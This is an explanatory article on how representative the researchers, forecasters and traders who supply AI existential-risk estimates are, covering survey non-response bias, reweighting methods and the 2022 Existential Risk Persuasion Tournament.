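# Representativeness of forecasters and traders in AI risk elicitation

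## Who answers questions about AI risk, and what the answers are for

AI risk elicitation is the practice of asking people, by survey, panel or market, for a probability or a judgement about harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, so estimates have to rely on people's judgement. The people who supply these judgements are mostly AI researchers, staff of AI companies and institutes, experienced forecasters, and traders on betting exchanges, who as a group differ greatly from the general public.

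A sample is representative of a population when the two match on the traits that affect the answer. The population must be specified, because the same sample can represent machine-learning researchers well but American adults badly. Whether a mismatch spoils an estimate depends on how the organisers gathered the answers and what they want to learn from them.

### How the answers come in

A one-off survey asks a chosen group a fixed list of questions. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority of very high answers can raise the mean well above the median, and here the mean gives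 a headline figure about three times as high for the same respondents.

A standing panel puts new questions to the same members over months or years. Its organisers often want domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan defines expert elicitation as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts" about something uncertain in their own field. Recruitment is rarely random. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts, the organisers wrote to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public self-nomination form and worked through professional networks. Applicants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions.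 Most of these routes depend on who knows whom or who wants to take part, and there is no complete list of AI risk experts to sample from instead.

Tournaments also score their participants. Participants give probabilities on many questions, and the organisers grade these forecasts once the outcomes are known. The organisers also combine the forecasts, usually in an average that gives more weight to accurate forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US intelligence agency's geopolitical tournament, selected the top 2% of its forecasters each season and called them superforecasters.

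In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if a stated event happens. A price of 30 cents is then read as a probability of roughly 30%. Anyone the exchange admits may trade, and larger stakes move the price further, so the price gives more weight to the beliefs of people who stake more money.

An opinion poll is meant to measure the views of a whole public. The pollster tries to reach a cross-section of it, then counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age and sex. Polls mostly report the share of people who agree with a statement, and less often a probability.

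### Checking a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

In a simple example, Ann and Ben forecast the same ten questions. When the questions are resolved, meaning settled against what happened, seven are yes and three are no. Ann answers 70% every time. Her squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each yes and 0.7² = 0.49 on each no, so her average score is 0.21. Ben answers 90% on the seven and 10% on the three, so he scores 0.01 on every question. Ben's forecasts are far more useful because they distinguish the questions that resolve as yes from those that resolve as no, even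 though Ann is perfectly calibrated and he is a little too cautious. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so Ann would score 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale of Atanasov and colleagues.

Neither measure works well for questions about human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. As long as it hasn't happened, the Brier scores of a forecaster who said 5% and one who said 1% differ by only 0.0024. Any track record has to come from other questions, and people argue about who is on the panel in place of comparing results.

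### Three targets

Some questions about AI risk are meant to estimate the probability of an event, such as extinction by 2100. Others are meant to measure the distribution of opinion in a population, such as the share of American adults who expect a catastrophe. Others are meant to find out what a population considers acceptable, such as how large a chance of disaster people would accept in exchange for better medicine, or which limits on AI they want. One survey item often has to serve more than one of these purposes. For example, "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" may be a forecast from people who ought to know, or a description of opinion within a profession.

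Surveys meant to measure public opinion or what risks the public finds acceptable need representative respondents. Kestin and Soares compare three groups who were asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. In March 2026, 93% agreed among people who had come to a Harvard book talk on AI extinction and had not yet heard it. The surveys differ in date as well as in respondents. Each figure can be accurate for its own respondents, but it would be a mistake to present the 93% as the view of Americans. That mistake matters more when the question is what risk is acceptable, because the whole public bears the risk, and knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody a better claim to decide what risk others should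 accept.

Whether AI causes a catastrophe does not depend on what any population believes, so a small, unusual group can be right about the probability when a perfect cross-section of the public is badly wrong. Unrepresentative participation is therefore one of several possible causes of error, and a critic has to show that it made the estimates less accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) even reports answers to the researchers' extinction question from 241 language models, which do not represent any population.

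*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared opinions with forecasts, using surveys from American presidential races between 1952 and 2008. The surveys asked the same people whom they would vote for, which is an opinion, and who would carry their state, which is a forecast. The majority's voting intention matched the state's winner in 239 of 345 races, and the majority's forecast matched it in 279. Rothschild and Wolfers then kept only the half of each sample that supported one party, about 19 people per race. Vote-share forecasts based on Republicans' expectations had a typical error of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for those based on the full sample's voting intentions. When only Democrats were kept, the corresponding errors were 7.0 and 7.5 points.

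That result applies only partly to AI. Voters knew how their friends and family leaned, and Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that each answer was as informative as a poll of about twenty acquaintances. Partisans overrated their own side, but the forecasts were accurate because the economists could measure that optimism across many elections and subtract it. No one can measure the bias of AI researchers or their critics this way, because there are no past extinctions to compare with their forecasts.

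### Ways of being unrepresentative

Critics of a sample usually start with its demographics, which are easy to see. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that 86% of traders in the 2024 election markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, were male and half were under 30. Demographic gaps are also the easiest to correct by reweighting, because a census provides the population's figures.

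Participants can also differ from the population in what they know. Organizers of expert panels deliberately choose people who know more, but whether the extra knowledge helps depends on the question. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* points out that on some topics no expert's knowledge gives a basis for prediction. Someone who builds language models knows a good deal about how they fail in testing and perhaps very little about how governments would respond to a disaster.

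Selection by prior belief is harder to spot. At the Harvard talk, which Soares gave, 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band beforehand, compared with 5% among the researchers. Part of the difference comes from the question, which told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and part perhaps from the two-year gap between the surveys. Knowledge does not explain it, because attendees who had read little on the subject started with estimates about as high as those who had read a great deal. More likely, people who already worry about extinction go to talks about it. Kestin and Soares note that career selection may have the opposite effect on AI researchers, lowering their estimates. This could happen if people who think a technology may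 kill everyone are less inclined to spend their careers building it.

An employee with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to play down its dangers, while a trader loses money by betting on wishful thinking. But a trader's position may not reflect what the trader believes. On the exchange PredictIt in 2016, people who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought Donald Trump contracts more heavily than comparable traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret these purchases as the donors' insurance against the result they feared.

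### What selection does to an average

Selection bias is the error that arises because those who take part differ in their answers from those who do not. When the cause is that invited people fail to reply, the name is non-response bias. For a simple average its size follows from an exact identity, which Crane and Strumpf use in their model of who trades:

participants' mean − population mean = Cov(participation rate, belief) ÷ average participation rate

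Cov is the covariance between p, a person's chance of taking part, and h, that person's belief. It is positive when people with higher beliefs are more likely to take part. If E is an average over the population, the participants' mean belief is E[ph] ÷ E[p], because each belief is weighted by its holder's chance of taking part. The covariance is E[ph] − E[p]E[h], so dividing it by E[p] gives the participants' mean minus the population mean, E[h].

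If 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%, their mean estimate is 5.6%. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second reply to a survey, it collects 60 answers of 20% and 80 answers of 2%, which average 9.7%. In the identity, dividing the covariance of 0.576 percentage points by the average participation rate of 0.14 gives the bias of 4.1 points.

The overall response rate does not by itself determine the error. If the two groups reply at 90% and 30%, 420 people answer instead of 140, but the mean is still 9.7% because the worried remain three times as likely to reply. If both groups reply at 14%, the mean falls back to 5.6%. This holds even if the respondents are all men under 30 from one city, because the covariance and the error are both zero as long as taking part has no connection with belief.

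A median, by contrast, can withstand moderate selection but change abruptly when selection is stronger. In the example it stays at 2%, the correct figure for the population, because the unworried still outnumber the worried among those who reply. If the worried group's response rate rose just above 40%, the median would jump to 20%.

Reweighting would correct the example if the surveyors could tell worried and unworried people apart in advance. They would count each worried respondent a third as much as each unworried one and recover 5.6%. To do this, they need a known trait that tracks belief, such as field of work, and its frequency in the population. No one has a record of who was worried about AI before the survey invitations went out.

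The error described so far is the distance from the population's average belief. That is the whole error when a survey is meant to measure opinion, but when it is meant to estimate the probability of the event, the population's average of 5.6% may itself be wrong. If the right probability were 10%, the skewed sample's estimate would have been closer to it than the average from a full census.

### Why variety helps an average

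There is another argument for a broad sample, and it concerns accuracy directly. People hold different pieces of information and make different mistakes, and averaging cancels mistakes that are independent of one another. Scott Page of the University of Michigan gives the expected squared error of a crowd's average as

B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

where B is the members' average bias, Var the variance of a single judgement, Cov the average covariance between two members' judgements, and n the number of members. Suppose there is no bias and single judgements scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that Var is 100. A hundred independent people then miss by about 1 point. If they have all read the same papers and Cov is 25, they miss by about 5, and a million more readers of those papers would not improve on that.

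Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, conclude that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgements differ most from everyone else's, sometimes even if that person is less skilled. They also find that when members share a bias, averaging their judgements still nearly always beats relying on one member, but the shared bias limits how accurate the average can be.

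The popular form of the argument overstates the benefit of diversity. Page's diversity prediction theorem states that the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Suppose the right answer is 10. Guesses of 4 and 12 average 8, with a squared error of 20 − 16 = 4. Guesses of 0 and 12 are more diverse and average 6, with a squared error of 52 − 36 = 16. The more diverse crowd is less accurate because its individual errors are larger. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) limits the benefit to crowds with the same average distance from the truth. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* adds that the theorem, as an identity, cannot show by itself whether diversity helps in practice.

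Under these formulas, crowds benefit from variety in judgements. Age, sex and nationality matter only if they go with different judgements, so demographic variety is a proxy, and a weak one on the evidence so far. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* lists three conditions that must hold before a small mixed crowd can be more accurate than a homogeneous one: social identity must predict the judgement, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' averages must fall on either side of the truth. Suppose men average 8% on some risk and women 15%. If the truth is 11%, an even mix averages 11.5% and is closer than either group alone. If the truth is 5%, adding women to a panel of men makes the panel less accurate. In seven survey studies, the conditions rarely all held, and the gain from mixing was typically very small.

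In the experiments in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, averages that combined intuitive and analytical judgements were more accurate than averages of either kind alone, in one study even though the intuitive judgements were individually less accurate. Skill can matter more than breadth. Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds of superforecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size, in both markets and polls. Identifying those superforecasters took thousands of forecasters and hundreds of resolved questions over several years.

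## Surveys of AI researchers and the people who did not reply

The most widely quoted figures on AI risk come from surveys of people who publish AI research. In the latest large survey, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, questioned more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. It ran the survey in December 2024 and posted the report in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve, in about 2054, an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, contrasts that date with OpenAI's release of an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and with the hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October.

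The thousand researchers who replied may have differed from the thousands who did not, or they may have accurately represented a profession that was wrong. The survey organisers have published a good deal about who replied, mostly for the 2023 round, which helps show which explanation is right.

### Whom the organisers invited

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that became a model for later ones. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents then had to assume that such a machine existed and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad ("existential catastrophe").

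Of the 549 people invited to take the survey, 170 replied, and on average they gave the worst outcome a probability of 18%. That average depends a lot on the mix of respondents. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas), 65% replied, and they gave it 24%. Among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 29% replied, and they gave it 8%. Respondents who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI gave it 18%, and those from a Greek AI association gave it 6%. If the four groups had counted equally, the average would have been 14%.

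AI Impacts invited people from publication lists instead of choosing experts itself. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach everyone who had published in any of the six the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). For 2023 they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. The response rate was 15% of the working addresses, or about 13% of all the names.

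All these rounds included a version of the five-outcome question, as did a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate | Probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two sets of conference-goers, a Greek AI association, the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | 18% (average) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% (median) |
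| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 20% | 2% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (median) |

The 18% is an average, while the other figures are medians. The comparable averages for AI Impacts are 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. AI Impacts also used a stricter definition of the technology, which requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

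The median stayed at 5% in all three AI Impacts rounds while the response rate fell by six percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but a constant bias would also keep the median steady. The 2019 survey reached the same kind of author as the 2016 survey, at about the same response rate, and its median was 2%, so differences of a few points between these surveys probably mean little.

### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

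In 2023 every respondent received the five-outcome question, whose worst outcome now included "human extinction" as an example. Each also received one of three direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the full wordings and results in the preprint of the same paper.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
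|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, one of five, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the "future AI advances" question, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

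Each person was shown one of the direct extinction questions at random, so each of these questions received fewer answers. Some readers mistakenly thought the smaller numbers meant that most people had skipped them. Each ordinary question was answered by at least 90% of the people who saw it.

Because the draw was random, differences between the direct questions cannot come from who took part. The question about loss of control covers only one route to extinction, so its answers should be lower than those to the question about AI advances in general, but they were higher. The mean also falls to 9% when people have to divide 100% between the worst outcome and four others. Wording alone shifts the mean by several points, which matters when judging how far participation distorts these figures.

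### Testing for non-response bias

AI Impacts tried to keep concern about AI from affecting who replied. It wrote to each researcher individually and described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It also tested payment by offering $50, or the same sum to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps reduce this bias because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

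People could still leave once they saw the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. The questions first mentioned human extinction on the third page, and nobody could go further without giving an answer. Of those who answered something, 95% reached the end. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, calculates how much the missing answers could have biased the median. If the least worried 5% dropped out before the end, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the last extinction question, the true median would be at the observed 45th percentile. So many people answered exactly 5% that both this percentile and the observed median are 5%. The 2022 round is less secure, since only 73% of its respondents finished.

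Most of the people who did not take part never opened the survey, so the organisers had to rely on public information about them. After the 2016 round, they compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents on citations, seniority, gender and country, and found only small differences. They looked up non-respondents again after the 2023 round and found that women had replied at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%. The women who replied generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so the survey's estimate of the risk would have been slightly higher if that group had replied as often as everyone else.

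Müller and Bostrom took a more direct approach by pressing a few of their non-respondents for an answer. A few answers are not enough to measure a difference between hundreds of people, but the method is the right kind of test because it collects opinions from people who had chosen not to give them. A larger version, with a random sample of non-respondents and a substantial payment, would be more useful than any comparison of citation counts.

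Comparing the public records of researchers who replied and those who did not cannot show whether one group was already more worried about AI. Two professors of the same age, sex, country and citation count can disagree completely about whether AI might kill everyone, yet they would look identical in such a comparison.

AI Impacts checked indirectly whether enthusiasts for AI safety had skewed the results, by asking respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace then looked only at respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered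 a subject are unlikely to fill in a fifteen-minute survey because they care about it, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the 5%.

This is the best of the checks, but it has two gaps. First, among researchers who had thought little about the subject, those who replied may still differ from those who did not. Second, the check covers only the median. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so too many of them in the sample would raise the mean even if the median did not change.

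A smaller survey supports the same conclusion. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts from academia, industry and AI safety, with a response rate of about 10%. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and resources. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such concepts. Because familiarity and worry are linked, the overall result depends on how many safety researchers the organiser recruits. The sample is also too small to give precise estimates for each of the three groups. If they were equal in size, each would have 37 members, and a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

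### The worst case

It is possible to say how wrong the surveys could be without assuming anything about the people who kept silent. Let r be the response rate and s the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, that share must lie between

r × s and r × s + (1 − r)

The lower figure is correct if no non-respondents would have answered 10% or more, and the upper figure if all of them would have. With a response rate of 15% and 40% of respondents answering 10% or more, close to the 2023 results, the range runs from 6% to 91%.

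The width of the range is 1 − r, here 85 points, regardless of how many people responded or what they answered. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, but its range is two points wider because its response rate was lower. This is a good argument for a suggestion in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post on the 2023 results, to invite a random 4,000 or so researchers and pay each respondent more, perhaps $100. If 40% of them replied, the survey would have 1,600 responses, fewer than in 2023, but the range would shrink to 60 points.

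Neither end of the range is believable. The true share would be 6% only if every researcher who puts the risk at 10% or more replied and fewer than one in ten of the others did. It would be 91% only if every researcher with a lower estimate replied and about 7% of the rest did. People ignore survey invitations because they are busy, the message went to spam, or they never answer surveys. These reasons have little to do with AI risk and affect both groups.

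In the same comments, in January 2024, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how large the bias might be if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. If 40% of respondents are worried, the share among everyone invited is then 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. The worried researchers would have replied at a rate of 33% and the others at 11%. Even with this effect, which is very strong for an invitation that does not mention risk, nearly one in five authors at leading venues would put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more. The share would be 25% if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, and 57% if they were half as likely.

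The best-known result, that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, is more sensitive to who replied. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%. If they were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only half of everyone invited, and any larger difference would put the profession's median below 5%. Grace's check on people who had thought little about the subject is evidence against such a difference, but a factor of 1.4 is too small to rule out. It is safer to say that a large minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously than that the typical researcher puts it at 5% or more.

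Nonresponse also makes it hard to compare surveys over time. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose somewhat or much slower than the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Many researchers may well have changed their minds between the two surveys, but the questions differed, and a change in who replied could produce a rise of the same size. If the share of researchers who wanted slower progress had stayed at 35%, but they had become twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would have made up 52% of respondents.

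### Which way the bias runs

Critics mostly suspect that the surveys overstate concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 round with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and has come to treat AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. The article also objects to the framing of the extinction question. The survey does have links to the movement, as it was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both give money for work on existential risk. Researchers who recognise the names on the invitation can guess the topic, and those who think it silly may delete the invitation. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and mentions that a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. She knows of a few people who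 did not take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts that the figure is so high.

However, the respondents do not seem to be mostly people alarmed about AI. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Two thirds of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. If recognition of the organisers drove the results, the extinction figures should be high mainly where the organisers are well known. But Grace found a median of at least 5% in every group checked, which included people educated in the United States, Europe and Asia, and people in industry and in universities.

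Expert surveys may also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers whose salaries and reputations depend on AI may be reluctant to believe, or to write down, that it could end in disaster. People who did believe it may have gone into other work, as Kestin and Soares suggest.

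That last effect influences who becomes an AI researcher, years before anyone sends a survey invitation, so it is separate from non-response bias and would remain even if everyone replied. It causes no error in a survey meant to describe the opinion of AI researchers, because the people who left are not AI researchers. But it may matter more than everything in the previous paragraphs when the survey is used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, since AI researchers as a group could lean towards reassuring answers.

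The evidence suggests that non-response modestly raises the mean and the share of people giving 10% or more. Safety researchers seem more willing to reply, and people who have thought most about the subject give higher figures. The low response rate among researchers educated in Asia offsets some of this bias. None of the published checks is precise enough to estimate the net effect.

### Reweighting and the Xbox poll

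Unrepresentative samples can sometimes give very good estimates after correction. Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman showed how in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). For the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, they polled about 346,000 people through Microsoft's Xbox games console. Of these, 93% were male, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers put Mitt Romney well ahead of Barack Obama, who won.

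To correct them, the four researchers asked participants for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The possible combinations of these answers form 176,256 cells, such as white male graduates under 30 in Ohio who call themselves moderate Democrats and voted for Obama in 2008. Most cells contained few or no participants, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates support in such cells partly from similar cells with more participants. They then averaged the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the electorate in exit polls from the previous election. The corrected figures were close to the leading averages of conventional polls.

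Suppose a poll is weighted by sex alone, and 45% of men and 60% of women support a candidate. A sample that is 93% male would show 46% support overall. Weighting men at 47% and women at 53% raises the estimate to 53%. The sample needs enough women to estimate their support, but it does not need them in the right proportion. Women made up only 7% of the Xbox poll's sample, but that was still about 24,000 women.

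The method worked because the researchers asked about traits that largely determine how Americans vote, and because the electorate's make-up on these traits was known. Someone's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, so once the poll had the right share of former Obama voters, it mattered much less that they owned games consoles. The method still assumed that, within a cell, Xbox players voted much like people who did not play, and this could be tested against the election result.

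The traits available for reweighting AI surveys are poorly suited to correcting for nonresponse. AI Impacts knows the gender of its respondents and roughly that of its population, but correcting for gender would barely change the mean risk estimate. Women make up about 10% of the researchers, and if they responded at 66% of the overall rate, they would be about 6.6% of respondents. If women put the risk five percentage points lower than men, reweighting would lower the mean by less than 0.2 percentage points. Correcting for region would raise it.

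For AI researchers, the equivalent of weighting by previous vote would be weighting by what they thought about AI risk before they were invited to the survey. Surveyors can ask respondents how much they had thought about the subject, as AI Impacts did, but they cannot weight by the answers without knowing how the whole profession would have answered. Finding that out would require another survey, which would also have non-respondents.

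Publication records offer a partial substitute. AI Impacts builds its invitation list from published papers, so it could check what share of invited authors and what share of respondents had written about AI safety. Weighting responses to match the invited group would correct for any over-representation of these researchers. It would not correct for worried researchers who have never published on the subject, and they may well be the larger group. Finally, the Xbox researchers could compare their corrected figure with a result within weeks, but there would be no such result to check a corrected extinction estimate against.

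### The mathematics forecast

In 2023, AI Impacts asked when it would be feasible for AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050, some 20 years later than respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel. In the December 2024 round, the median was about 2054. The two rounds, a year apart and with largely different respondents, agreed closely, but both were wrong by more than two decades.

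Non-response could account for this only if most of the researchers who ignored the 2024 survey expected such a solution within about two years, and there is no sign that they did. Todd, who forecast faster progress than most, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and he found hardly anyone who had predicted what happened. If the surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests, the profession as a whole would have given a date later than 2054, which would have been even less accurate.

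The wording experiments also suggest that the researchers had no firm view that a sample could misrepresent. In the 2023 survey, those asked about every task gave machines an even chance of doing them all better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so all of these gaps come from the questions.

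The profession therefore almost certainly shared the error in the mathematics forecast, and averaging does not remove shared errors. If everyone on its list had replied, AI Impacts would have known exactly what AI researchers believed in December 2024, but the forecast date would still have been decades too late. Their 5% estimate for extinction is not necessarily too low as well, because people can misjudge when AI will solve a famous problem and still be right about how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe.

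## The 2022 tournament on existential risk: experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked 169 people for months of work and paid more to those who forecast well. AI Impacts, by comparison, asks researchers for about fifteen minutes and pays them the same whatever they answer. The tournament's organisers included the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the first superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to have experts and superforecasters talk until they converged on good predictions. They did not converge, and one group's estimate of AI risk was several times higher than the other's. Which estimate to believe depends partly on how people ended up in each group.

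### Recruiting the two groups

The organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and elsewhere. In their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they sought people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements, and the organisers gave places to those with the most expertise.

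According to the tournament's full report, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part, though some published accounts reverse these numbers. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The figures for "AI experts" therefore come from about 32 people.

The report also confirms that the groups had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. According to an appendix, those who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields.

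### Four stages of argument

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59 questions, many covering several dates. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, the merged teams looked at other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe and a random selection of shorter-run questions, and explain their reasoning. The explanations came to more than five million words.

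Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and some participants blamed the format. In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post in which Karger and Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute released the results, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. Others complained of careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050.

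### Reciprocal scoring

An organiser cannot yet reward forecasts about 2100 for their accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The tournament instead used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser divides forecasters into two independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. The organiser can calculate the prizes as soon as everyone has answered.

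The method works only if people expect the others to be careful. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If all three answer 0, none of them gains by changing alone, so they could settle on that answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling arrives at the same number.

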